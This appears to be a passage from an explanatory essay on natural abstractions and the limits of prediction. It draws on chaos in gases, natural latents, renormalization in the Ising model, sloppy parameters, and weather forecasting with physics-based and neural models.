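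For a thoroughly mixed gas, each of them has a point. Pressure doesn't help to locate the molecule, but no other feasible measurement does either. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) similarly predicts that a system's natural abstraction will answer questions about its overall distribution but not about a particular element. Before the gas has mixed, though, Soto's case is stronger than he made it, because an observer who cares about one molecule should record which end of the box it started in, and pressure, temperature and volume don't include that.

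Soto then concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, because an observer with different instruments would distinguish different states and might have a different best summary. Wentworth agreed. Soto asked why this didn't worry him, since an AI might develop a strange goal and reshape its concepts around it. Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game whose winning condition appears only near the end, a good player gathers resources and information that would help with almost any condition. Such a learner picks up whatever abstractions its environment offers and builds instruments to go beyond its senses. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for how closely such learners would converge, and Wentworth offered none in the exchange.

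### How far a better measurement reaches

Wentworth's reply about the molecule depends on how quickly errors grow. Suppose that an initial error e₀ grows exponentially at a rate λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent, so that after time t it has become e₀ × e^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the predictability horizon:

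t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/e₀).

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with precision, so every tenfold improvement in the initial measurement adds the same fixed amount of time. Doubling the horizon means squaring the ratio Δ/e₀. An observer who starts with an error of a thousandth of the tolerance would have to reduce it to a millionth of the tolerance.

The formula assumes that the tolerance stays fixed while the error grows. If 1,000 cells double every hour and the initial count is off by 1%, the error after ten hours is more than 10,000 cells, but there are about a million cells, so the count is still off by 1%. This growth is exponential but not chaotic, and the count remains a good abstraction. A molecule in a box is different because its error grows while the box stays the same size.

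For colliding objects, the horizon is easier to measure in collisions than in seconds. If each collision multiplies the error by a factor g, the horizon is ln(Δ/e₀)/ln(g) collisions. Wentworth calculates g for a row of balls hit almost head-on. A ball that starts at a slightly wrong angle and rolls a distance L arrives off-centre by L times the angular error. The line between the two balls' centres, which sets the new direction, is then wrong by L/(2R) times the original angular error, where R is the radius of a ball. For balls of ordinary size a metre apart, g is about 17, and Wentworth notes that collisions at random angles amplify the error more.

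Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, derive a factor of 1 + 2l/r for such collisions, where l is the average distance between collisions and r is the radius of each object. They also estimate how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty, the least uncertainty that physics allows, to grow to the radius of one object. After that, nobody could predict which object takes part in the next collision. The table gives the factors that follow from their figures, and how many more collisions a hundredfold better measurement would let us predict if quantum uncertainty did not limit prediction.

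| System | Growth in error per collision | Extra collisions from a hundredfold better measurement | Collisions before quantum uncertainty takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 4,250-fold | 0.55 | Fewer than 1 |
| Water | 4.6-fold | 3.0 | Fewer than 1 |
| Billiards | 70-fold | 1.1 | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 5-fold | 2.9 | 25 |

The factor for air is probably too high. Albrecht and Phillips use an average distance between collisions of 340 nanometres, but the usual figure at ordinary pressure is about 70 nanometres, which would lower the factor to roughly 900. *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, by van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago, provides an independent estimate. In a thin gas, each collision multiplies errors by about one over the reduced density, which is the average number of molecules in a cube as wide as one molecule. The reduced density of air is about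 one thousandth, so each collision multiplies the error by about a thousand. Measuring a hundred times more precisely therefore extends a prediction by about two-thirds of the time between collisions.

Even that is optimistic for predicting the whole gas, because molecules pass on their errors when they collide. Van Zon and colleagues model this by giving each molecule a clock that counts how many times its error has grown by a set factor. When two molecules collide, both clocks are set to one more than the higher reading. In a very large gas, the clocks advance by about 4.3 for each collision that an average molecule undergoes, and simulations of hard discs and spheres agreed with the model. At that rate, measuring a hundred times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions.

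### Why compute does not help

Even a computer that followed every molecule in the box with perfect arithmetic would turn a small error in the starting data into a large error in the forecast. If each collision multiplies errors a thousandfold, it uses up three correct decimal digits of the initial measurement. A molecule of air collides about five billion times a second, so forecasting its path for one microsecond would take about 15,000 correct digits. Doubling the length of the forecast requires roughly twice as many computing steps, plus some extra work to handle the longer numbers, but the initial measurement has to improve by another factor of 10 to the power 15,000.

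Those digits do not exist. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that quantum uncertainty about where a molecule of air will strike its neighbour is 2.9 nanometres, about 18 times the molecule's radius. With the shorter distance between collisions, it would still be about eight times the radius. Even an ideal observer could not reliably predict the next collision. Precision therefore limits prediction in a gas, and the world itself caps that precision. The horizon formula also applies to the weather, though errors there grow far more slowly.

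AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that in general some predictions are unreliable however intelligent the predictor is, and suggests that these include some predictions about human brains. Albrecht and Phillips give a rough argument for a similar conclusion. Random motion of molecules makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond. When someone tosses and catches a coin by hand, this makes the coin's rotation uncertain by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. Chaos can thus turn a microscopic accident into a large-scale result that people can record and remember for years, although nobody could have predicted it.

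In other systems the scarce resource is compute. A pseudorandom generator turns a short string of random bits into a much longer string that looks random. An observer with unlimited compute could try every possible short string until one produced the longer string, but cryptographers believe that no practical amount of compute is enough. Lang, Chan and Jenner raise a related problem for the whole theory. Some functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so their output can contain all the information in the input yet be useless for recovering it. Mutual information treats the input and output as equivalent. Information can therefore reach a distant observer in a form that only a learner with vastly more compute could use.

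### Concepts that translate

The telephone theorem does not establish that two learners end up with the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address that question in *Natural Latents* with two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities inferred rather than observed. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

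Her variable must satisfy two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variable is known. It accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated samples of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either sample, and once the temperature is known, the details of one sample provide no further information about the details of the other.

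They assume that Bob's variable also mediates, meaning that it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, so it is something the two parts have in common, and Bob's variable must therefore determine it. The converse also holds, because Bob could choose the complete state of X₁ or of X₂ as his latent variable, since each mediates trivially. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be possible to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

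The result still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

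A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, since every other mediator contains it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that a system will tend to represent natural latents if it predicts one part of the world from another and has limited bandwidth somewhere in between. This expectation is informal, not a theorem, but it connects the two views, because limited capacity would then push learners towards the summary that the environment determines.

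The gas also limits how precise that summary can usefully be. A cubic millimetre of air contains nearly 3 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and because of random variation among them, the temperature of the surroundings can be estimated from the sample only to within a few parts in a billion. If the temperature is the only unknown and lies between 200 and 400 kelvin, specifying it that precisely takes fewer than 30 bits. A predictor that could store a thousand bits would be no better at predicting one such sample from another than a predictor that could store 30.

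The theorem guarantees translation only if Bob's variable mediates, meaning that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Many learners with limited capacity have no such variable. Suppose two observers watch the gear from the first section, and one remembers which of three equal sectors it is in while the other remembers which of four. Let X₁ and X₂ be the angle as read from two different teeth. Neither observer's summary mediates, because the two readings still agree on the exact angle within a sector. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the four-sector observer often cannot recover the three-sector concept.

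A more capable Bob is most likely to break the other assumption, that he and Alice make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell require them to agree only about X₁ and X₂. This is easy to satisfy for distant samples of a gas in equilibrium, because chaos and quantum uncertainty stop any observer from predicting better than the temperature allows. But a stronger predictor is interesting mainly where it predicts better than people do.

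What happens then depends on which of Alice's conditions fails. Suppose Bob discovers a faint sound wave in the box that links the pressures of the two samples. Temperature no longer accounts for everything the samples have in common, so mediation fails. Redundancy still holds, since either sample reveals the temperature, and the proof requires only redundancy of Alice's variable. Bob's model must therefore still contain the temperature, along with the wave. Suppose instead that Bob's better thermometers show that one sample is slightly warmer than the other. The samples now give different temperatures, so redundancy fails at his level of precision. Bob needs two temperatures, and Alice's single temperature is only an approximation that works when the difference is too small to matter.

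## A magnet seen from far away

In a gas at equilibrium, random variations average out over short distances, so it is not very surprising that a few totals are enough to describe it. A magnet at its critical temperature is a harder case, because its variations come in every size. Physicists have worked out how quickly the main quantities in such a magnet fade with distance, which lets us apply both views of abstraction to one system.

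The standard simplified model of a magnet is the Ising model, a square grid in which each site holds a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts the alignment. In a cold magnet nearly all the spins point the same way, while in a hot one the alignment extends over only a few sites. At the critical temperature between the two, large patches of up spins contain patches of down spins, which contain smaller patches of up spins, and so on.

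### Blocks of blocks

The renormalization group is a procedure for finding out which features of a system still matter from further away. For a grid of spins, the first step is to divide the grid into blocks two sites wide and replace each block with a single spin that follows the majority, chosen at random if there is a tie. The second is to shrink the picture by half, so that the blocks are as far apart as the sites were. The third is to work out what magnetic field, coupling between neighbours and other settings would make an ordinary grid of spins behave like this grid of blocks. The steps are then repeated with blocks of blocks.

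At the critical temperature, with no magnetic field, the settings eventually stop changing at values that physicists call a fixed point. If the settings start slightly away from it, each step that shrinks lengths by a factor b multiplies the deviation by b^y, where the exponent y depends on the kind of deviation. In the two-dimensional Ising model, y is 15/8 for a magnetic field and 1 for a change in temperature. Ten steps with b = 2 magnify a slight field about 440,000 times and a slight change in temperature about 1,000 times. Over the same ten steps, a deviation with y = −2 shrinks to about a millionth of its original size.

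Physicists call a deviation relevant if it grows and irrelevant if it fades. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant ways look the same from far away, even if their atoms are very different. This is why the Ising model can describe fluctuations both in a real magnet and in a liquid at its critical point, where the liquid becomes indistinguishable from its vapour.

Each kind of deviation acts on some quantity inside the magnet. A field acts on the spins, and temperature acts on the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring pairs agree. The scaling dimension of a quantity, written Δ, is the exponent that says how fast its correlations fade with distance at the critical point. Between two places a distance r apart, the correlation is proportional to

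r^(−2Δ).

In a system with d spatial dimensions, the scaling dimension is Δ = d − y. For d = 2, this gives 2 − 15/8 = 1/8 for the spin and 2 − 1 = 1 for the energy.

The constants of proportionality depend on the details of the grid, but we can set them to one to see the trend. At distance 100 the correlation is 100^(−1/4), or about 0.32, for the spin and 100^(−2), or 0.0001, for the energy. If we treat both quantities as Gaussian, a correlation of ρ gives −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information, which is close to 0.72ρ² when ρ is small. The spin's correlation is about 3,000 times the energy's, and because the correlation is squared, the spin gives about ten million times as much information.

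| Distance | Correlation of spins | Bits from the spin | Correlation of energies | Bits from the energy | Spin bits per energy bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,800 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.076 | 0.0001 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.023 | 0.000001 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 32 billion |

Both columns of bits fall towards zero, so the spin and the energy would both count as lost under the telephone theorem, which concerns unlimited distances. Scaling dimensions measure how much is left at each finite distance, which Lang, Chan and Jenner found the theorem does not do.

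### Compressing one region to predict another

This ranking comes from physics alone. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, ask what a learner with limited capacity would keep. They consider a magnet wrapped around a long cylinder and divide it into a region V, a buffer, and everything beyond the buffer, E. The learner must summarise V in few bits while predicting E as well as possible, which is the information bottleneck with E as the relevance variable.

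Their proof follows the statistics across the buffer one ring of sites at a time. The influence of each ring on the next splits into separate patterns, and each ring weakens a pattern by a factor of e^(−2πΔ/L), where Δ is the pattern's scaling dimension and L is the number of sites around the cylinder. If the buffer is three times as long as the circumference, the spin pattern keeps about 9% of its strength and the energy pattern keeps less than a hundred-millionth. In the limit of a very long buffer, the best summary depends on V only through the pattern with the lowest scaling dimension. In the Ising model, that pattern is the magnetisation at the edge of V.

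When β, the value placed on prediction relative to the cost of a bit, is low, the best summary records nothing at all. Gordon and colleagues show that it starts to record the leading pattern at

β = e^(4πΔL_B/L),

where L_B is the length of the buffer. For the Ising model this is 4.8 when the buffer is as long as the circumference and 111 when it is three times as long. At higher thresholds the summary begins to track further features, one after another. These jumps fit Wentworth's claim that refinement comes in steps.

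A numerical check of the prediction used a critical Ising magnet three sites around, with a single spin as the summary. The summary was random below the predicted threshold and closely followed the edge magnetisation above it. The magnet was very small, and the explicit solution holds only near the first threshold. The proof also assumes that interactions are short-range and that one quantity fades more slowly than all the others.

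### The trade-off as a zoom

For Gaussian variables, all the thresholds have exact formulas. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, use them to show that β acts as the scale of coarse-graining. They define

b = β/(β − 1).

If a learner compresses a system optimally and then compresses the result optimally, the final summary is still optimal. The two values of b multiply, as successive reductions in length do. For example, compressing twice at β = 2, where b is 2, is equivalent to compressing once at β = 4/3, where b is 4. When β is very large, b is close to 1 and the learner keeps everything useful. As β falls towards 1, b grows without limit and the learner keeps nothing.

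In the Gaussian case, a quantity whose correlation with the target is ρ becomes worth recording once β exceeds 1/ρ². If the spin and energy in the table were Gaussian, then at distance 100 the spin would enter the summary at β = 10 and the energy at β = 100 million. Between those values, the learner's abstractions would get finer only by recording the spin more precisely. The learner would use 11.7 bits on the spin before recording anything about the energy, and 17.5 bits at distance 1,000.

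So the environment determines the order of the quantities, and a learner's capacity determines how far down the list it goes. This produces a plateau like the one in the gapped world, and at distance 100 a learner with 13 bits is already past it.

Thirteen bits is very little, though, and any modern computer could store the energy as well. Recording it would gain the learner only seven billionths of a bit, and the learner would usually run out of data well before running out of storage. A correlation of ρ stands out from chance only after about 1/ρ² independent observations, so the learner would need about ten observations to notice the link between distant spins and about 100 million to notice the link between distant energies.

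The ranking also depends on what the learner wants to predict. Kline and Palmer give an example in which the target is a random external force acting on the system. If the force varies much more at short wavelengths than at long ones, the order can reverse, and the learner discards the long waves first. They warn that this construction runs into problems in a continuous system. They also construct a target for which the best quantities to track are not waves. Their results cover only Gaussian systems with finitely many variables, so they could not have derived the Ising exponents this way.

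### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Similar rankings turn up in the parameters of scientific models. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) uses the Fisher information matrix to measure how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its parameters. Each eigenvalue of the matrix measures the response to one combination of parameters. Changing a stiff combination, which has a large eigenvalue, alters the predictions noticeably, while changing a sloppy one, which has a small eigenvalue, has almost no effect. A combination whose eigenvalue is a million times smaller takes a million times as much data to measure equally well.

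In their first model, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays where it is or moves to one of the six nearest sites, and each starts at 1/7. After one time step, the particles' positions reveal all seven parameters equally well. After several steps, some combinations of the parameters are easier to measure than others. The easiest is the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by their average drift, the diffusion constant (how fast they spread out), and finer details of the hopping pattern.

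According to the formula for late times, letting the particles run 100 times longer gives 1,000 times as much information about the creation rate and 10 times as much about drift, but only a tenth as much about the diffusion constant and a thousandth as much about the next combination of parameters. This explains why physicists can predict how ink spreads in water without knowing the shape of a water molecule, and why they could not work out that shape by watching the ink.

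The second model is an Ising magnet on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. Machta and colleagues repeatedly discarded half the sites in a checkerboard pattern and calculated how much the remaining spins revealed about the original parameters. Two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the field and to the distance from the critical temperature, kept nearly all their information. For the other combinations, each halving of the sites cut the information to about a half, an eighth or a thirty-second. At those rates, six halvings would cut it to 1/64, about 1/260,000 or about one billionth. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (2021) also connects stiff directions with the relevant directions of the renormalization group.

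These physical models clearly separate the scale of the parts from the scale of the observations. Many models elsewhere in science do not, but Machta and colleagues found similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) argues more generally that people can understand a complex world because simple theories of large-scale behaviour are hidden inside complicated small-scale processes.

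However, the eigenvalues in these models are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious gap between the stiff and sloppy ones. If each is ten times smaller than the last, every tenfold increase in data makes one more combination of parameters measurable, so refinement never stops, as in the sloping world.

### What another parameter costs

Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, estimated the loss in a small example. They start by choosing a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to the possible parameter values before seeing any data. They choose the prior under which the planned experiment should yield the most information about the parameters.

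For a coin of unknown bias that someone will flip only once, this prior gives equal weight to "always heads" and "always tails", and no weight to the values in between, which one flip could not distinguish. More flips justify more values. For a quantity between 0 and 1 that an instrument measures with a typical error of 0.1, the best prior uses five values. With unlimited data, the values merge into a continuous range.

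More data can also justify more parameters. In the main example, a radioactive source contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates, and a Geiger counter measures its activity at two times. When the measurements are very noisy, the best prior allows only decay rates of zero or infinity. With less noise, it also allows sources in which both isotopes decay at the same rate, a model with one parameter. With even less noise, it allows the two rates to differ.

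One parameter is appropriate when the noise is about a seventh of the initial signal, and two when it is about a fiftieth. Reducing the noise sevenfold takes about 50 times as many repetitions, which Mattingly and colleagues compare to the difference between "a week's data and a year's". Their example is easy compared with more realistic models, in which some parameters could not be measured even with centuries of data and would require a different kind of experiment. With unlimited data from the original experiment, though, their method would justify an arbitrarily complicated model.

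Data is the scarce resource here. Mattingly and colleagues say that their case for simple models does not rest on the difficulty of simulating electrons or on human limitations. By their criterion, a learner with enormous computing power but only a week of measurements would still use one decay rate. They also note that the simplified models their method selects are typically easy for people to understand, as the one-rate model is.

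Their criterion is a proposal for choosing a prior, and not every statistician would accept it. The prior it selects almost certainly excludes the parameter's true value, which they consider acceptable in a theory that deliberately ignores small details. A learner could instead keep both decay rates and remain uncertain about the difference between them, but this can distort its expectations. Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, is skewed by a parameter combination that the experiment can't measure, so it gives almost no weight to either end of the range of the one combination that the experiment does measure. The prior that maximises information avoids this, and *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017) notes that adding more irrelevant parameters leaves it unchanged.

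### Who chooses the blocks?

Critics of the idea that learners converge point out that coarse-graining involves choices. A physicist chooses how to group the sites, which details to eliminate and how many couplings to track. Different choices can give different results, so the surviving quantities may partly reflect the physicist's choices.

A bad choice of blocks can hide something important. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, forming a checkerboard pattern over long distances. Averaging over two-by-two blocks cancels the spins out and removes this pattern. But flipping every second spin turns the system into an ordinary magnet, and relabelling spins does not change mutual information. A learner that compressed one region to predict another would therefore find the checkerboard without anyone choosing blocks. Experimenters can also obtain scaling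 dimensions directly from correlations. The ranking is a property of the system, even though some methods fail to find it.

The choice of target is harder to dismiss, since Kline and Palmer show that it can reverse the ranking. The choice of experiment matters too. Machta and colleagues expect no hierarchy when experiments are designed to measure one parameter at a time, because sloppiness appears only when the data reflect the collective behaviour of many parts. The equivalence with the renormalization group therefore supports convergence among learners that predict distant or large-scale behaviour, as many useful predictions do, but not among learners with arbitrary interests.

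A broader objection is that physics uses different theories at different scales, and these theories do not blend smoothly into one another. Ray optics, for instance, treats light as travelling along lines and predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, as at the edge of a rainbow. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness with fine fringes beside it. As the wavelength shrinks, the fringes crowd closer together and the peak grows brighter, so the ray picture never becomes fully accurate there. A learner with data from every scale might therefore end up with many partial pictures instead of a single set of natural abstractions.

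The renormalization group implies some of this patchwork. Each fixed point has its own ranking of quantities, and a system may pass close to several fixed points as we zoom out. A magnet slightly above its critical temperature looks critical up to a distance called the correlation length. Beyond that, it looks like a collection of independent patches, and the critical scaling dimensions no longer describe it. The defensible claim is that the world fixes a ranked list for each scale and target, and that learners with the same scale and target will agree about the top of the list. An AI that worked mostly at scales people rarely deal with could have unfamiliar concepts without contradicting this claim.

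In a patchwork of theories, coarser ones can remain in use alongside finer ones. Lens designers still trace rays, and they use wave optics when they need to know how sharply a lens can focus.

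## Weather forecasts under seventy years of growing compute

Like a magnet at its critical temperature, the atmosphere has structure at every size, from gusts a few metres across to waves that span a continent. Forecasters have simulated it on computers since 1950, and their machines have become many orders of magnitude faster. Few other kinds of prediction have such a long record of how extra compute affects the results.

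A numerical forecast starts from an estimate of the present weather, which forecasters call the analysis. The computer divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell change over a few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the time of the forecast. The model includes anything smaller than a cell only through a formula for its average effect. If the cells are 16 kilometres wide, that usually includes a single thundercloud. The grid spacing therefore sets the scale of the model's abstraction, and a model with a finer grid tracks more quantities.

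### A day per decade

The first computer forecasts, made at Princeton in 1950, were of weather that had already happened, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). Real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. Grid points in the Princeton forecasts were roughly 700 kilometres apart. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started in 1979 with a spacing of about 200 kilometres and reduced it to about 40 kilometres in 2000, 16 in 2010 and 9 in 2016.

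From the 1980s to 2015, computing power grew about tenfold every five years, and forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade. Each extra day therefore coincided with a hundredfold increase in compute. ThatsMaths' *Joining Forces to Improve Weather Forecasts* (2024) gives a similar rate for ECMWF, whose seven-day forecasts are now about as accurate as its five-day forecasts were in 2000 and its three-day forecasts were in 1980.

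Halving the grid spacing of a weather model gives four times as many columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long, so the amount of computation rises eightfold. Selz and Craig (2023) ran ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, at a spacing of 20 kilometres, which took 2,900 processor-hours, and at 2.5 kilometres, which took 1.3 million, about 450 times as many.

By the eightfold rule, going from 200 to 16 kilometres takes about 2,000 times as much computing power, but computing power grew tenfold every five years, or a millionfold over thirty years. Much of the rest went to things like more detailed physics and about a hundred passes of the model to prepare each analysis. ECMWF also ran 50 additional forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, an ensemble that shows how uncertain the main forecast is.

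Bauer and colleagues warn that the contributions of better models, better observations and better methods are hard to separate. A more accurate model lets forecasters use more observations, which improve the forecast further. The two hemispheres provide a natural experiment, because a global model covers both with the same computer and the same grid. Southern forecasts used to be clearly worse, since the south is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. They caught up after 1999, when forecasters learned to make good use of satellite data through 4D-Var, a method that adjusts the model's starting state until a short run fits all the observations over several hours. 4D-Var needs a lot of compute, but the south's extra gain came from observations and method.

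Missing observations can also ruin a forecast made with plenty of computing power. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 put a large atmospheric wave in the wrong place over Europe. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasters traced the mistake to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind measurements are sparse. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to the observed weather, the error over Europe fell by about half.

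### Lorenz's finite sum

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded chaos theory, gave a reason to expect that finer grids would eventually stop improving forecasts. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that some fluids obey exact laws but look random to any observer whose measurements are slightly wrong.

Suppose a forecaster knows the wind perfectly down to some scale but nothing about smaller eddies. The unknown eddies disturb those twice their size, which disturb eddies twice as large again, until the error reaches whole weather systems. Each stage takes about as long as an eddy takes to turn over. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, the wind speed across an eddy grows as the cube root of its size. The turnover time is size divided by speed, so it grows as size to the power ⅔. Halving the size therefore multiplies the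 time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

If the last and slowest stage takes time T, the total is

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

If T is 5 days, the predictability horizon cannot exceed 13.5 days, however fine the grid. The table shows how the horizon approaches that limit if each halving of the grid spacing takes eight times as much compute.

| Scales resolved | Compute, relative to one scale | Horizon in days |
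|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 134 million | 13.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 13.5 |

Going from five scales to ten takes about 33,000 times as much compute and extends the forecast by 1.2 days. Adding all the finer scales would extend it by about three more hours. This limit is stricter than the one for colliding molecules, where each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by the same amount as the last.

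The result depends on the slope of the energy spectrum, which describes how energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes. The slope is −5/3 in the example above. With a slope of −7/3, halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 0.79, and starting from the same 5 days gives a horizon of 24 days. With a slope of −3, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so each halving adds another 5 days and the horizon has no limit. Leung recounts in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* that Lorenz studied the first two slopes and guessed the result for the third.

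*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 slope at the scale of weather systems. Measured winds have a slope closer to −3 for features more than several hundred kilometres across, and about −5/3 only for smaller ones. The sum should still be finite, because smaller scales add less and less to it, but the figure of 13.5 days is only an illustration.

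*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the widely quoted two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, not to this calculation. Charney's group found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. In more recent simulations, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

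Forecasts have not yet reached Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig explain that errors in today's analyses are usually large enough at the scale of weather systems to grow there directly, rather than spreading up from small eddies first. Errors spreading up from small eddies would dominate if forecasters cut the initial error to 10 or 20% of its present level. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly conclude that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of smaller weather features. Better knowledge of the large-scale starting state can therefore still extend forecasts.

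How far ahead forecasters can predict also depends on what they are predicting. Bauer and colleagues give limits of hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation. Long-range forecasters average over space and time to find what is still predictable. So the atmosphere sets a smallest useful scale for a given lead time, and forecasters using a finer grid have to average over the extra detail.

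### Forecasts that blur

Neural networks trained on past weather perform this averaging without anyone programming it. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a network that makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, on a grid of a quarter of a degree (about 28 kilometres at the equator). The network did significantly better than the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. In Selz and Craig's experiments, a similar network called Pangu-Weather had about the same three-day wind errors as ICON at 20 kilometres, but used 16 processor-hours instead of 2,900. Once such a network is trained, compute hardly limits forecasting. But the network's skill depends on decades of observations, and on the physics-based model that combined them into a complete record of past weather.

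Developers usually train these networks to minimise squared error, which rewards blurring. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the town it hits will have a wind of 20 metres per second while the other stays calm. A forecaster who picks a town has a total squared error of 0 if she is right and 800 if she is wrong, or 400 on average. Forecasting 10 metres per second for both towns gives an error of 200 every time, even though neither town can have that wind.

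The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the average outcome. The forecaster controls only the second part, so the best forecast is the average over all outcomes still possible. Small features become unpredictable first, so they fade from the forecast first, as the lowest-variance components do in reverse water-filling.

This also determines how much a forecast should blur. If the best forecast has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, its departures from normal weather should be ρ times as strong as the real ones. Forecasters usually treat a correlation of 0.6 as the limit of useful skill, and at that limit the predicted departures should be 40% weaker than the real ones.

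GraphCast blurs much less than this. Vonich and Hakim cite a comparison in which its ten-day forecasts varied only 7% less than the observed weather, which makes it one of the networks that blur least. This is probably because its developers trained it on forecasts of up to three days, so the training did not directly reward averaging over everything uncertain on day ten. In Vonich and Hakim's own tests, GraphCast smoothed humidity the most.

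Other networks avoid blurring by producing an ensemble of possible outcomes. Their developers can train them with a score equal to the average distance between the ensemble's forecasts and the actual weather, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. For either town, an ensemble in which every forecast is 10 metres per second scores 10. One in which half the forecasts are 0 and half are 20 scores 5, so training favours keeping the two outcomes separate.

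Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined 50-member ensembles from several such networks, all started from the weather of 26 June 2021. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of wind energy at small scales. But at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, the ensemble members already differed about as much in their first output, after 6 or 12 hours, as they ever would. The small features in each member were plausible but gave little information about which features would actually occur.

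The detail was not entirely realistic either. None of the three networks showed the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones, and GenCast and AIFS-ENS built up extra energy at the finest scales. A fourth model, NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a neural network, did transfer energy to larger scales but had too little energy at small ones.

### Skill at thirty days, in hindsight

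Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They ran a coarser version, with a one-degree grid, from the recorded weather on a date in 2020 and compared its forecast with what happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

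They did this for 732 starting times. The adjustments, which were about as large as typical errors in an analysis, cut the squared error at ten days by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit up to 32 days of weather, the correlation with the real pressure pattern stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

This method requires knowing the future weather, so it cannot yet produce forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that suitable starting conditions exist, and argue that large-scale weather must therefore be predictable for at least a month. But they could adjust about ten million numbers to match weather that was already known, and a match found this way does not by itself show that the weather was predictable. Similarly, a programmer can find a starting number that makes a random-number generator reproduce any record of thirty coin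 tosses, without being able to predict the next toss.

In the main set of 732 forecasts, they adjusted the starting state to fit only the first 14 days, yet some skill lasted until nearly day 30. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adjusted run was still close to the real weather on day 14, and the rest was in effect an ordinary forecast from a fairly good analysis. Trying to steer GraphCast towards weather from a different year would be a more informative test. If that worked equally well, we could learn little about the atmosphere from the original result.

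Some of the adjustments seem to correct real mistakes. On average they strengthened the tropical circulation, and independent balloon measurements suggest that the weather record underestimates it. Forecasters could apply this average correction in advance, but it reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

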